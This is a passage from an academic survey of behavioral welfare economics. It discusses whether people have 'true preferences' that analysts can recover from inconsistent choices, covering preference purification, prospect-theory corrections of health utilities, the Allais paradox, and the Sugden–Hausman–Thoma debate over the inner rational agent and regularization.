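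Hausman concludes that preferences are more like judgments than feelings, and judgments can rest on errors. Suppose Jill, who is allergic to peanuts, prefers the soup to the salad because she believes the soup contains no peanuts. If it does contain them, her preference is mistaken by her own standards. An analyst can correct it without knowing her tastes better than she does.

The definition also gives a reason to expect true preferences to be consistent. If x is more valuable than y all things considered, and y more valuable than z, then x must be more valuable than z. A dish's position on a counter should make no difference, because it is no reason to value the dish more. Hausman makes a weaker claim for completeness, that preferences must rank every pair of options if they are to settle every choice. These conditions describe a finished evaluation. Whether people ever finish one, or would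 reach the same result twice, is a psychological question, and Bernheim's view that people construct judgments for the occasion gives a reason to doubt it.

Hausman treats preferences as evidence about well-being and does not think that well-being consists in getting what one prefers. Preferences are usually good evidence because they depend heavily on how people expect each option to affect them. The evidence is poor if people's beliefs are false, if they knowingly act against their own interests, or if some distorting psychological mechanism has shaped the preference. Hausman's examples of such flaws include overconfidence, inertia, inattention, myopia and addiction. An economist doing a cost-benefit analysis should not rely on what people would pay for something if flaws like these have distorted the figure.

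Hausman supports preference purification as a way of measuring welfare but has serious reservations about nudges. One can therefore hold that people have true preferences, and that economists should try to find them, without believing that governments should steer people towards satisfying them.

### Working back from choices to preferences

To find true preferences, the analyst needs a theory of how they produce choices. Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein set out a general version in 2008. As in Bernheim and Rangel's framework, a person faces a set of options A under a frame f, but Salant and Rubinstein also suppose that she has underlying preferences that the frame does not affect. The frame triggers a rule of thumb, which determines her choice together with her preferences. An analyst who knows the rule can try to infer her preferences from her choices. A planner can then pick a frame that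 leads the person to choose what she truly prefers.

To apply this view to the mug experiment, an analyst might assume that a mug has one true value v, that choosers report v, and that owning a mug makes sellers multiply v by some factor. The medians of $7.12 for sellers and $3.12 for choosers then imply a factor of about 2.3 and a true value of $3.12. This gives the analyst a single figure, whereas P* gives only a range. But the analyst could also assume that people underrate a mug until they have one, so that sellers report v and choosers divide it by about 2.3. The true value is then $7.12, and this model fits the two medians equally well. The analyst therefore needs a reason besides fit to decide which group is in error.

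In papers published in 2007 and 2008, Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin set out a method for identifying mistakes about probabilities. It involves inferring a person's beliefs from her choices between bets, assuming only that she prefers more money to less and a better chance of winning to a worse one. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads three times in a row, and a gambler can choose between a bet that pays $10 if the next toss is heads and one that pays $9 if it is tails. If she takes the $9 bet, she must think tails is more likely, because she would rather have $10 than $9. The coin is fair, so her belief is mistaken. The analyst can then infer that she would have taken the $10 bet if her beliefs had been correct.

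This method is persuasive because the observed frequency of heads and tails provides an outside standard, which the choice between an apple and a Mars bar lacks.

In other models, the error comes from attention. Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer proposed one in 2013 that treats each good as a bundle of attributes, such as quality and price. A rational consumer would give each attribute a constant weight, but shoppers in the model give extra weight to the attribute that stands out because it differs most from the average of the goods on offer.

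In an invented example, a shopper's true value for a camera is what its quality is worth to her minus its price. When she chooses, she gives one and a half times as much weight to whichever of the two is further from its average among the cameras on offer.

| Camera | Quality is worth | Price | True net value | Value as she sees it, choosing from two | Value as she sees it, choosing from three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
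| Basic | $100 | $40 | $60 | $110 | $40 |
| Better | $150 | $80 | $70 | $145 | $30 |
| Luxury | $160 | $200 | −$40 | not on offer | −$140 |

When the shop has only the basic and the better camera, quality stands out and she buys the better one. When the shop adds the luxury camera, its high price makes price stand out, and she switches to the basic one. P* leaves the basic and better cameras unranked. Under the salience model, the better camera is worth $10 more to her, and an analyst with enough observations of her choices can recover the constant weights that show this.

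The conclusion depends on treating the constant weights as her true preferences and the shifting ones as distortions. That is plausible if she learns nothing about the other two cameras from the luxury one. But if seeing it leads her to suspect, correctly, that $80 cameras break easily, her switch to the basic one is not a mistake, and an analyst using the model would wrongly correct a sound decision.

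### Correcting a patient's answers

Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker developed an influential method for quantifying such corrections. Infante and colleagues describe it as meant for cases such as a physician choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The physician has the patient's answers to an earlier survey about health and risk, but they are inconsistent.

Health economists rate states of health on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health. In a method known as the standard gamble, they ask a person to compare living in some impaired state for certain with a gamble that gives full health with probability p and death otherwise. They vary p until the two seem equally good. According to expected utility theory, a rational person values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If she is indifferent at p = 0.9, the impaired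 state must have a utility of

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90.

People depart from expected utility theory in ways that prospect theory, a model by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, tries to describe. They overweight small probabilities, underweight large ones, and are loss averse. The patient's answer of "0.9" therefore mixes her view of her health with her reactions to probabilities and losses. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) propose using prospect theory to interpret her answers and expected utility to decide on her behalf.

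The correction depends on what the patient sees as a gain or a loss. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, explain the usual assumption that people take as their starting point whichever outcome stays fixed while the question varies. In a standard gamble this is the impaired state. Let U be its true utility. Full health is then a gain of 1 − U, and death is a loss of U. At the point of indifference, the gain and the loss balance once the patient has weighted them:

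w⁺(p) × (1 − U) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × U.

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights she gives to the probabilities of a gain and of a loss, and λ measures loss aversion. Rearranging gives

U = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λw⁻(1 − p)].

van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004), in *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities*, restate this formula and the values recommended when an analyst cannot measure the patient's own. The values come from Tversky and Kahneman, who used the weighting function

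w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ),

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, and λ = 2.25. A 0.9 chance of full health then gets a weight of about 0.71, and a 0.1 chance of death a weight of about 0.17. The corrected utility is

0.71 / (0.71 + 2.25 × 0.17) ≈ 0.65.

Correcting only for loss aversion would give 0.80, and correcting only for probability weighting would give 0.81.

Correcting the utility from 0.90 to 0.65 greatly changes the estimated benefit of a treatment. Health economists measure that benefit in quality-adjusted life years, which multiply time by the utility of the state in which a person spends it. Suppose a $35,000 treatment would restore this patient to full health for ten years. Under the uncorrected figure, she gains one quality-adjusted life year, at a cost of $35,000. Under the corrected figure, she gains 3.5, at $10,000 each.

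Suppose the physician could operate, with an 80 per cent chance of full health and a 20 per cent chance of death. Since 0.80 is more than the corrected utility of 0.65, the theory favours operating. But the patient has said she would want a 90 per cent chance of full health before taking that gamble. Operating would follow her true preferences, as the theory defines them, even though her answers imply she would refuse. This is defensible only if her reluctance is an error that she would want someone else to correct.

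Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker would rather let people reconsider inconsistent answers in an interview than correct the answers by formula. They recommend the corrected utilities for cases where such an interview is impossible. An interview also lets the person say whether she accepts the correction, which an unconscious patient cannot do.

### Testing the corrections

True utility can't be observed, so researchers usually test whether a correction brings different methods of measurement into agreement. The 2001 study compared the standard gamble with questions in which respondents name a certain outcome that would be as good as a gamble with a fixed probability. The correction removed the discrepancy between the two methods.

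Other studies compared the standard gamble with the time trade-off, which involves no risk. If a person finds 20 years in some state as good as 13 years in full health, the state has a utility of 13/20, or 0.65. Uncorrected standard gambles usually give higher values. van Osch and colleagues collected both measures from 45 healthy people, using six descriptions of rheumatoid arthritis. The formula above brought the standard-gamble values down so far that they fell well below the time trade-off ones. A rival version of the correction, in which people see every outcome as a gain, agreed with the time trade-off best. (For our patient, that version would give 0.71 instead of 0.65.)

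Van Osch and colleagues nonetheless favour the original formula. They argue that time trade-off values are themselves too high because people are reluctant to give up years of life. That may be right, but then the benchmark also needs correcting, and they had no figures for how much loss aversion raises it.

Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, corrected both methods at once. They measured loss aversion and probability weighting for each of 97 students instead of relying on standard values. Before correction, the standard gamble gave an average of 0.75 for the mildest of three health states, and the time trade-off gave 0.67. After correction, the averages were 0.51 and 0.49, and the gap between the methods was no longer statistically significant for any of the three states. However, clear gaps remained for all three when the researchers fitted standard mathematical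 curves to each student's answers.

The students' typical weights were also much closer to the actual probabilities than Tversky and Kahneman's. With the medians that Lipman and colleagues found (γ = 0.92 for gains and 0.84 for losses, with λ = 2), the formula gives the patient who answered 0.9 a corrected utility of about 0.77, not 0.65. A physician who has only the patient's survey answers might not know which figure to use, and the two figures lead to opposite decisions about an operation with a 70 per cent chance of success.

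Agreement between two methods is encouraging, but both could still be wrong in the same direction. Lipman and colleagues note that the official Dutch value for the mildest state is 0.876, far above their corrected values, and call for further work with people other than students. They also decline to call loss aversion irrational. They set out to explain why the two methods disagree, and an analyst can accept their explanation without concluding that a patient's dislike of losses should not influence her treatment.

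Researchers may sometimes do better to ask a different question than to correct people's answers. The 2005 study of inconsistencies used five methods to measure utility among 65 economics students in Murcia, Spain. Prospect theory improved on expected utility when the students compared a gamble with a certainty, but not when they compared two gambles. If that result holds more widely, researchers could ask people to choose between two gambles and use their answers without correction.

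### When choices alone give the wrong ranking

These models yield more definite answers than P*. P* is not always cautious, which weakens the possible objection that a cautious analyst should settle for its less definite answers. In the earlier example of four menus, P* ranked b above c because the person never chose c when b was available.

Now imagine that the options are products on a shelf and that b comes in a large box that hides c. She likes c best, then a, then b. Offered b and c, she sees only b and takes it. Offered all three, she sees a and b and takes a. Offered a and c, she sees both and takes c. This explains all four choices. If this explanation is right, c is better for her than b, but P* ranks b above c.

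In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2011) study choices by people who overlook some of their options. Economists who infer preferences from choices usually assume that people consider every option, but research in marketing and psychology has found that shoppers often overlook brands. In the published version (2012), they point out that such a person may still have a well-defined preference and follow it among the options she is aware of. They show how an analyst can deduce both what she prefers and what she notices from her behaviour, and warn that seemingly compelling welfare judgments can mislead if the analyst does not specify how the person chooses.

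The analyst still has to know which options she missed. Suppose instead that she ranks a first, then b, then c, and that a and b are in the same aisle. She visits that aisle only if b is on sale, so she overlooks a whenever b is missing. The same four choices follow:

| Menu | What she takes | What she notices if b hides c | What she notices if b draws her to a |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | a | a and b | a and b |
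| {b, c} | b | b | b and c |
| {a, c} | c | a and c | c |
| {a, b, c} | a | a and b | a, b and c |

If b hides c, then c is the best of the three for her, but if b draws her attention to a, then c is the worst. We cannot tell which is true from her choices alone, but we can infer part of her ranking if we assume that removing an option she has overlooked never changes which of the others she notices. She switches from a to c when b is removed from the menu of three, so she must have noticed b when it was there. Since she chose a, she prefers a to b in both cases. To rank c, the analyst needs other evidence, such as where the products were placed or which aisles she visited.

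Bernheim and Rangel could reply that choices made without seeing c do not belong in the welfare-relevant domain. If the analyst knows that b hides c, he can exclude her choices from {b, c} and {a, b, c}. But no remaining menu contains both b and c, so he observes no choice between them. She chooses c over a and a over b, which implies that she prefers c to b if her preferences are transitive. The model assumes transitivity, but P* does not.

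The analyst can test that assumption by offering b and c side by side. If b was hiding c and the model is right, the chooser will now take c. Bernheim and Rangel could count this choice, and once they excluded choices made with c out of sight, P* would also rank c above b. Nobody has found a comparable test for the mug and the snack, because the people in those experiments could see everything on offer.

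## The critique of the inner rational agent

When a person makes conflicting choices about a mug or a snack under different frames, an economist may want to treat one of them as an error. He then has to claim that she would have chosen the same way under every frame if she had reasoned correctly, because no option was hidden from her and she had no obvious false belief. Infante and colleagues ask what this correct reasoning consists of and why it should lead to a single answer. They conclude that nobody has described it, and that it may not exist in many of the cases that interest behavioral economists.

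### What purification has to assume

Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria director needs her diners to have true preferences that stay the same whichever dish is in front. These preferences must also be complete, at least for the dishes on the counter. If a diner has no true preference between cake and fruit, the director has no reason to favour either layout.

Preferences that track something in the world might have these properties. A preference for cheaper electricity, for instance, ranks tariffs by price. But economists who purify preferences want to make people better off as judged by themselves, so true preferences have to be the person's own judgments. Infante and colleagues add that an economist with an objective measure of well-being would have no use for purified preferences, because he could apply the measure directly.

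The consistency must then come from how people reason, which the standard theory of rational choice doesn't describe. Its axioms specify how a person's preferences must fit together, but not how she arrives at them. Thaler and Sunstein list the faults of human decision-making but don't describe how people would decide without them. Hausman goes further by treating preferences as judgments and holding that sound judgments cannot contradict each other. But sound reasoning may still not settle whether someone prefers cake or fruit, and Hausman accepts that it can leave pairs of options unranked.

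Infante and colleagues call the missing reasoner the inner rational agent. They find the idea most clearly in a 2010 paper by Hausman and Brynn Welch, who object that nudges, unlike rational persuasion, reduce people's control over their own evaluations and choices. Psychological mechanisms shape everything a real diner does, whether or not anyone has rearranged the counter. Infante and colleagues therefore infer that whoever loses control must be a reasoner who responds only to good reasons and sits inside a psychological shell. Thaler and Sunstein's list of faults is consistent with this model. Inattention keeps information from the inner agent, limited intellect causes errors in its calculations, and weak self-control prevents it from carrying out its decisions.

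This reading of Hausman and Welch is a little uncharitable. A person can lose control of a decision in an ordinary sense, for instance when a salesman hurries her into signing a form, and we can say so without imagining a perfect reasoner inside her. The objection to purification doesn't depend on that reading, though, because the director still needs to know what her diners would choose without their faults.

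### Joe and SuperReasoner

Thaler and Sunstein remark that real people lack the mind of Albert Einstein, the memory of IBM's Big Blue computer and the willpower of Mahatma Gandhi. Infante and colleagues imagine someone who has all three, called SuperReasoner. He is modeled on Joe, an ordinary man who chooses between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria. Joe takes whichever is displayed more prominently, and would pay a small premium to get it. SuperReasoner has no limits of attention, information, intellect or self-control, but is otherwise the same as Joe, including in his feelings.

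By Thaler and Sunstein's standard, Joe truly prefers whatever SuperReasoner would choose. The director therefore needs to know whether SuperReasoner's choice would depend on where the cake is.

Joe would pay extra for whichever dish is in front, which shows that he isn't indifferent between the cake and the fruit. If he were, a few pence off the price of either dish would be enough to make him choose it under both layouts.

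One reason to think that SuperReasoner might do the same comes from Michael Bacharach, an economist who studied how people describe their decisions to themselves. Joe may see one counter as offering "the cake at the front" and "the apple at the back", and the other as offering "the apple at the front" and "the cake at the back". His preferences conflict only if a theorist counts these as two options, cake and apple, rather than four. Bacharach argued that decision theory has no rule for deciding which options are the same, so SuperReasoner could choose as Joe does without violating any principle of the theory.

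Bacharach's point is correct, but an economist could use it to explain away almost any inconsistency. Infante and colleagues also grant that it is weaker against Hausman, who can reply that a cake's position is no reason to value it more.

Suppose, then, that SuperReasoner agrees that position is irrelevant. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he still has to weigh health against enjoyment. Infante and colleagues know of no argument, in behavioral economics or in the theory of rational choice, that there must be a uniquely correct way to weigh them. If there is no such way, SuperReasoner has no preference between the two in Hausman's sense. Yet he still feels Joe's inclination to take whichever is in front. He breaks no rule of sound reasoning by acting on it, since he doesn't claim that being in front makes the cake any better.

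A critic could insist that a rational agent always chooses on the basis of a preference, and so cannot leave such a gap. A common argument for this is the "money pump", in which someone with inconsistent preferences pays a trader for a series of swaps and ends up with the item she started with. Infante and colleagues answer that a trader could take nothing from a person who refuses every swap, even though no single ranking explains her behaviour. And if rationality did require SuperReasoner to fill the gap, he might have to do so arbitrarily. The director could not discover a preference that an imaginary being had made up to satisfy an axiom, and would have little reason to regard it as Joe's.

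In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2021) takes money-pump arguments more seriously but agrees that they would not help the director. If the director held Joe to SuperReasoner's arbitrary ranking, she might override choices that were not against his interests.

Infante and colleagues stipulate that SuperReasoner cannot rank cake and fruit. A defender of purification could stipulate that he can, but would need a stronger assumption than the critics do. Inferring an error from Joe's reversal alone requires that there be a correct ranking of cake and fruit for Joe, and the critics can block the inference by showing that there may not be one. They have shown this for cake and fruit, but not for cases like the electricity tariffs, where price determines the correct ranking.

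### Fast and slow thinking

Psychology may have a place for the inner agent. Many psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, reflective thinking, which Kahneman called System 1 and System 2. Thaler and Sunstein use this distinction in their account of human error. One might therefore identify the inner agent with System 2 and the psychological shell with System 1.

Economists have built several models along these lines. In 2004 Bernheim and Rangel explained addiction as the interaction of a "cold" mode that plans ahead and a "hot" mode that responds to cues. Infante and colleagues find this reasonable for someone who repeatedly tries and fails to give up a drug, but they are more sceptical when such models are applied to everyday decisions. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, for example, explained students' caution about laboratory gambles by supposing that the students had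 deliberately limited their own access to cash to avoid spending it.

But even if there are two systems, the reflective one may not have consistent preferences. Automatic processes evolved before reflection, so they must once have produced reasonably successful behaviour without it. We have no obvious reason to expect that reflection can work independently of them. In Kahneman's account, System 2 typically becomes active when System 1 runs into difficulty. System 2 may be good at supporting decisions but unable to rank cake and fruit by itself.

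In 1996 Kahneman had himself criticised the economist Charles Plott for a similar assumption, that people have coherent preferences which they discover through practice and incentives. As Sugden (2024) recounts in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Kahneman objected that Plott used psychology only to explain departures from rational choice, as if rational choice needed no explanation. He compared this to a science of vision that studied only illusions. People overestimate distances in fog, and this error shows that they use blur as a cue to distance. Researchers who took accurate vision for granted would miss the mechanism behind both accurate and mistaken judgements.

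Sugden expected Kahneman to welcome the critique of the inner rational agent and sent him a copy in February 2015. Kahneman disagreed, replying that people prefer some contexts to others for making decisions. Most people, he said, would say that they express their "true self" better when they are calm or have had time to reflect, and many feel that this self would eat fewer sweets than they do. On this view, a policy that helps them eat fewer sweets follows their own choice among their conflicting preferences.

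Kahneman offered some informal evidence. He and Tversky had asked people whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing one already bought, and whether they would buy one after losing the same amount in cash. People who considered the lost ticket first often said no, then changed to yes when they came to the lost cash, while those who considered the lost cash first said yes and did not change their minds. Kahneman took this to mean that people regard their answer about the cash as closer to what they really want. But he acknowledged that the method sometimes fails. When people saw that they had answered the same problem differently when it was described in terms of deaths rather than lives saved, they were "dumbfounded" and could not say which answer was truer.

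Kahneman's reply is stronger than the appeal to System 2 because it does not require a perfect reasoner. Sugden answered that it still requires people to pick the same context as most truly theirs every time they are asked, and he doubted they usually would. Kahneman then clarified that the preferences he had in mind were not rational in the classic sense, "only less unreasonable than some alternatives". Their remaining disagreement was largely over the empirical question of how often people make such stable judgments.

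### Explaining choices without true preferences

A psychological model might still contain a component that we could identify as a person's true preferences. Sugden (2015), in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, searches for one in models of attention. Hungry people pay more attention to the energy and taste of a Mars bar than to the health benefits of an apple, which explains why hungry office workers ordered more Mars bars for the following week. To call their choice an error, the analyst needs to know how much attention each attribute deserves. Equal attention is not a neutral standard, because it depends on how the analyst counts attributes. The apple has two points in its favour if health and slimness are separate attributes, but only one if they are a single attribute. The analyst also cannot define correct attention as whatever leads to the true preference, since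 he needs correct attention to find out what that preference is.

In the salience model of Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, the constant weights represent the shopper's true preferences. According to the model, an analyst can observe these preferences in what the shopper would pay for a good when she has nothing to compare it with. Sugden asks why that situation should be authoritative. People are highly suggestible when they have to price a good in isolation. If an interviewer first asks whether they would pay a particular sum, their final answers move towards it.

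Sugden concludes that true preferences serve no explanatory purpose in the model. That goes slightly too far, since we need the constant weights to predict whether a shopper will switch from one camera to another. If the better camera's quality were worth much more to her, she would buy it whether or not the luxury one was on display. But the predictions would be identical if we called the weights a baseline rather than true preferences, and nothing in the model makes the baseline correct.

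Decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend proposed in 1993, gives a more detailed account of deliberation. A person's attention moves at random between possible events. When she considers one, her preference shifts towards the action that would be better in that event, and she decides once the preference is strong enough. Sugden imagines Jane, who is moving to a city for a few years and must buy or rent a house without knowing whether prices will rise. Suppose she spends 60 per cent of her time thinking about a rise and 40 per cent about a fall. Under some simplifying assumptions, she will tend to choose as if she believed that the chance of a rise was 60 per cent. But thinking about a rise doesn't make it more likely, and how long she thinks about it is not evidence of which choice is right for her.

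### Savage changes his mind

Leonard Savage, who set out the classic axioms of expected utility theory in 1954, once found that his own choices violated them. The French economist Maurice Allais had presented him with two decisions. In one, he could have

- Gamble 1: $500,000 for certain, or
- Gamble 2: a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.

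In the other, he could have

- Gamble 3: an 11 per cent chance of $500,000, and otherwise nothing, or
- Gamble 4: a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, and otherwise nothing.

Savage chose Gambles 1 and 4, as many people do. To see the conflict, let u be the utility of each prize, in millions of dollars, with nothing at zero. If he prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, then

u(0.5) > 0.10 u(2.5) + 0.89 u(0.5), so 0.11 u(0.5) > 0.10 u(2.5).

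But if he prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, then 0.10 u(2.5) > 0.11 u(0.5). No utility function satisfies both inequalities. Someone who follows the theory can choose Gambles 1 and 3, or Gambles 2 and 4, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either pair.

Savage felt he could not keep preferences that violated his own axioms. He therefore redescribed the gambles as a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets:

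| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

In each decision, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes, so he ignored them. For the other eleven tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. Both decisions therefore depended on whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He found that he would not, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and felt that he had corrected an error.

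Savage's axioms did not require him to revise his choices in the way he did, although the revision looks like the discovery of a true preference. Infante and colleagues point out that he had introduced a third decision, between $500,000 for certain and a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000, and consulted his inclination about that. His three inclinations were inconsistent, and he let the new one decide because he felt surest of it. That was reasonable, but someone who felt surer about Gamble 4 could have kept it and given up Gamble 1. Savage himself regarded such decisions as a matter of reflection more than deduction, and admitted that he still felt drawn to his original choices.

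His experience shows that a person who accepts the axioms can settle on preferences that satisfy them, but most people have never heard of the axioms. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, imagines one of them replying to an interviewer who points out a reversal. She says that she has no firm preference, that she feels inclined towards x under one frame and y under another, and that she sees no need to reconsider either choice. She would be rejecting completeness, an axiom that Savage defended only on practical grounds, since he recognised that people sometimes feel an indecision that is distinct from indifference.

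Hausman thinks the critics pay too much attention to the Allais gambles, because some theories of rational choice permit the common pattern of choices. But if those theories are right, an economist who used expected utility theory to correct Savage's original choices would be correcting choices that were not mistaken.

### Behaving "as if" the odds were different

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker's health-utility correction treats probability weighting as a bias, so an analyst could apply it to the Allais gambles. Under prospect theory, people can choose Gambles 1 and 4 if the difference between a 99 and a 100 per cent chance counts for much more than the difference between a 10 and an 11 per cent chance. With Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function for gains, the first difference increases the weight by about 0.088 and the second by about 0.009. The correction would set both increases to 0.01.

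Infante and colleagues ask what mistake this corrects. A person would be making a mistake if they tried to calculate the expected utility of each gamble and used the wrong probabilities, but hardly anyone chooses that way. The people in these experiments have just read the probabilities and could repeat them correctly. They behave *as if* they had false beliefs about the probabilities only when we compare their choices with a calculation they never attempted.

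Expected utility theory predicts choices fairly well, because people generally like larger prizes and better chances of winning them. It roughly describes what people choose, which is different from describing how they think. Infante and colleagues suspect that economists confuse the two because of the way they build models. Economists usually start with a standard utility function and add a variable for each psychological effect, which is a sensible way to improve predictions. But removing those variables can then look like removing a person's errors, when it only restores the original model.

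This objection has less force when people really do have false beliefs. A gambler who expects tails because the last three tosses were heads may well say so if we ask. Her answer would be evidence of a mistake, and we wouldn't have to infer her beliefs from a model of her choices.

### Regularization

Infante and colleagues accept a more modest use for such corrections, which they call regularization. Suppose an economist's model of unemployment assumes that every job seeker has one home. Some real job seekers have two homes and some have none, so she assigns each of them a location by a more or less arbitrary rule. She doesn't claim to have discovered where they truly live. Similarly, a physician could adjust a patient's inconsistent answers to fit expected utility theory without claiming to have found preferences the patient was unaware of.

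Sugden states the procedure formally. A planner chooses

- D, a theory that describes people's actual preferences reasonably well;
- N, a theory of consistency that he thinks his own judgments should satisfy; and
- ρ, a rule that converts any preferences permitted by D into preferences permitted by N.

In the health-utility correction, D is prospect theory and N is expected utility theory. The rule ρ keeps the patient's estimated utility function but sets the parameters for loss aversion and probability weighting to 1. Sugden suggests that D should permit every preference relation that N permits, and that ρ should not change preferences that already satisfy N. The correction meets both conditions. For example, if a patient who answered 0.9 was not loss averse and did not distort probabilities, her utility would stay at 0.9.

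Regularization uses the same arithmetic as purification and gives the same figure, 0.65, for the patient in the earlier example. But the physician can no longer tell her family that this figure represents what she really thinks. It is his own judgment, made because somebody has to make the decision. If he operates with an 80 per cent chance of success, he has to admit that he chose to disregard some of her reluctance.

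Sugden argues that this is the most consistent reading of what Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed. They deny that inconsistent answers are a sign that the patient is irrational, and they acknowledge that the existence of true preferences is controversial. Sugden also gives a reason why the planner should be consistent even if the patient isn't: a health service makes decisions on behalf of citizens, who can expect it to justify those decisions consistently. People choosing for themselves are free to take one decision at a time without worrying about whether their choices fit together.

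The planner still has to make some choices of his own. For instance, he could fit expected utility theory to the patient's answers without estimating prospect theory first. This might give a different figure, possibly one closer to her actual choices, and Sugden leaves open which method is better. Regularization also doesn't rule out paternalism, since a planner may use regularized preferences to decide when to nudge people, as long as he doesn't claim to be correcting their errors.

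### The exchange with Hausman

Hausman questioned three criticisms that he found in the paper: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that we have little evidence of what they are, and that governments should help people to choose instead of trying to satisfy such preferences. He also saw a use for purified preferences even if well-being is objective. When people are mainly concerned with their own interests, what they would prefer without false beliefs and other failings can help us judge what is good for them.

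Hausman also argued that we can attribute a true preference to Joe without imagining an agent inside him. Suppose Joe cares about his health and appearance in general, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. These are facts about a real person, and they suggest that health and appearance matter more to him than sweets. We can conclude that he truly prefers the fruit. In other cases, Hausman suggested, experimenters could learn about people's preferences by presenting the options without bias.

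Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answered that only one of the three criticisms was theirs, namely that we have no general reason to expect context-independent true preferences to exist. Someone who accepts that true preferences exist could still make the other two, which concern a lack of evidence and threats to people's autonomy. They also explained that "inner rational agent" is only a name for an assumed capacity to form context-independent judgments by reasoning without error. They do not accuse economists of believing that a person literally consists of a rational agent in a shell.

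They then retold Joe's story without the word "binges". Joe values his health and appearance, but he also values small pleasures. He admires people who keep their resolutions, but thinks there is room in life for spontaneity. When he is hungry in the cafeteria and sees the cake, he decides it is worth it. At home, no longer hungry and looking at his waistline in the mirror, he regrets it. But if he had reached the counter without enough money for the cake, he might have regretted having to eat the cheaper fruit. To conclude that he truly prefers fruit, we need a reason to trust his judgment at the mirror over his judgment in the cafeteria. We could ask Joe which judgment better represents him, but his answer may depend on where he is when we ask.

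The suggestion about unbiased experiments has a similar problem. An experimenter can ask people to choose between two options or to put a price on each. Neither method is obviously biased, yet for some pairs people systematically choose one option and put a higher price on the other.

The retelling shows that regret in one setting is not enough to establish a true preference. But it relies partly on facts that were not in Hausman's example. If Joe regretted the cake in every other setting, and never regretted the fruit, Hausman's conclusion would be much more plausible. We would have to study Joe over time to know which story describes him better.

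Hausman has since moved away from purified preferences as a standard for nudges. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2025), he argues that Thaler and Sunstein's standard is inconsistent with the finding that people construct their preferences when they have to choose. He defends a different standard for judging whether people are choosing badly.

### Does the critique reach Bernheim and Rangel?

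Infante and colleagues describe Bernheim and Rangel's method as similar to purification, because it lets the analyst discard choices that people made when their reasoning was impaired. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden accepts that ranking options by the remaining choices does not involve an inner rational agent, but he maintains that discarding choices does.

Thoma defends the method as a whole, although she thinks the critique succeeds against most other work in the field. She argues that economists who believe in true preferences face a dilemma. If these preferences are actual states of mind, everyone who reverses a choice has acted against her better judgment at least once, which is implausible for people who choose Gambles 1 and 4. If they are only the preferences a person would have under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with her present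 interests. For example, a person might have no wish to read if she had all publicly available information, but that is no evidence about whether reading is good for her now.

To escape the dilemma, Thoma proposes starting with what people care about in their options, such as taste, health and cost. People form a preference by combining these desires when they have to choose, much as Bernheim describes. A choice can then be a mistake by the person's own standards if it serves her desires badly. But desires are often too vague to determine a complete ranking. For example, one snack may be healthy and tasty but expensive, another tasty and cheap but unhealthy, and a third cheap and healthy but bland. There may be no single correct way for her to rank them.

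P* allows for this vagueness. If someone always takes x over y, x appears to serve her desires better. If her choices conflict and we have no clear evidence of a mistake, each represents a permissible way of combining her desires. The analyst therefore leaves the options unranked and doesn't have to suppose that an ideal reasoner would have ranked them. Thoma concludes that the critique is not enough to justify Sugden's more radical proposal, the opportunity criterion, which judges arrangements by what people are free to obtain.

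Sugden objects that desires may depend on context just as choices do. Hunger may change how much a person cares about taste, not only which snack she chooses. Thoma would then have no fixed desires to start from. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to reconstruct a complete ranking, but a smaller one for P*. If a person chooses x over y in every context, P* ranks x above y however her desires change. If a change in her desires changes her choice, P* leaves the pair unranked.

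Sugden's objection matters more when the analyst discards a choice as a mistake. He doesn't object to one of Bernheim's examples, in which Norma knows that a yellow box contains pears and a red box contains apples, but misremembers and takes the yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas. If she had looked inside, she would have taken the red one. He is more troubled by a case about investments. Norma puts one value on an investment when she is told its payout and another when she is told the equivalent rate of return. She doesn't understand compound interest, so Bernheim and his co-researchers trust the value she gives when told the payout.

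Sugden replies that a payout and a rate of return are two ways of describing the same investment, and neither is more correct. To say that Norma misjudged the rate, we have to assume that she tried to work out the payout from it and got it wrong. If she has no training in finance, she probably didn't try. This is the "as if" objection again, but it is weaker here than it was for the Allais gambles. The people who faced those gambles knew the prizes and the odds, whereas Norma may not know how much money she will receive. If so, she doesn't fully know what she is buying, however she decides.

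Thoma raises a different worry about discarding choices, which applies even to clear mistakes. Some economists defer to people's choices out of respect for their freedom, and would do so even when people are wrong about what is good for them. It is not obvious why those economists should stop deferring when people are wrong only about how to get what they want.

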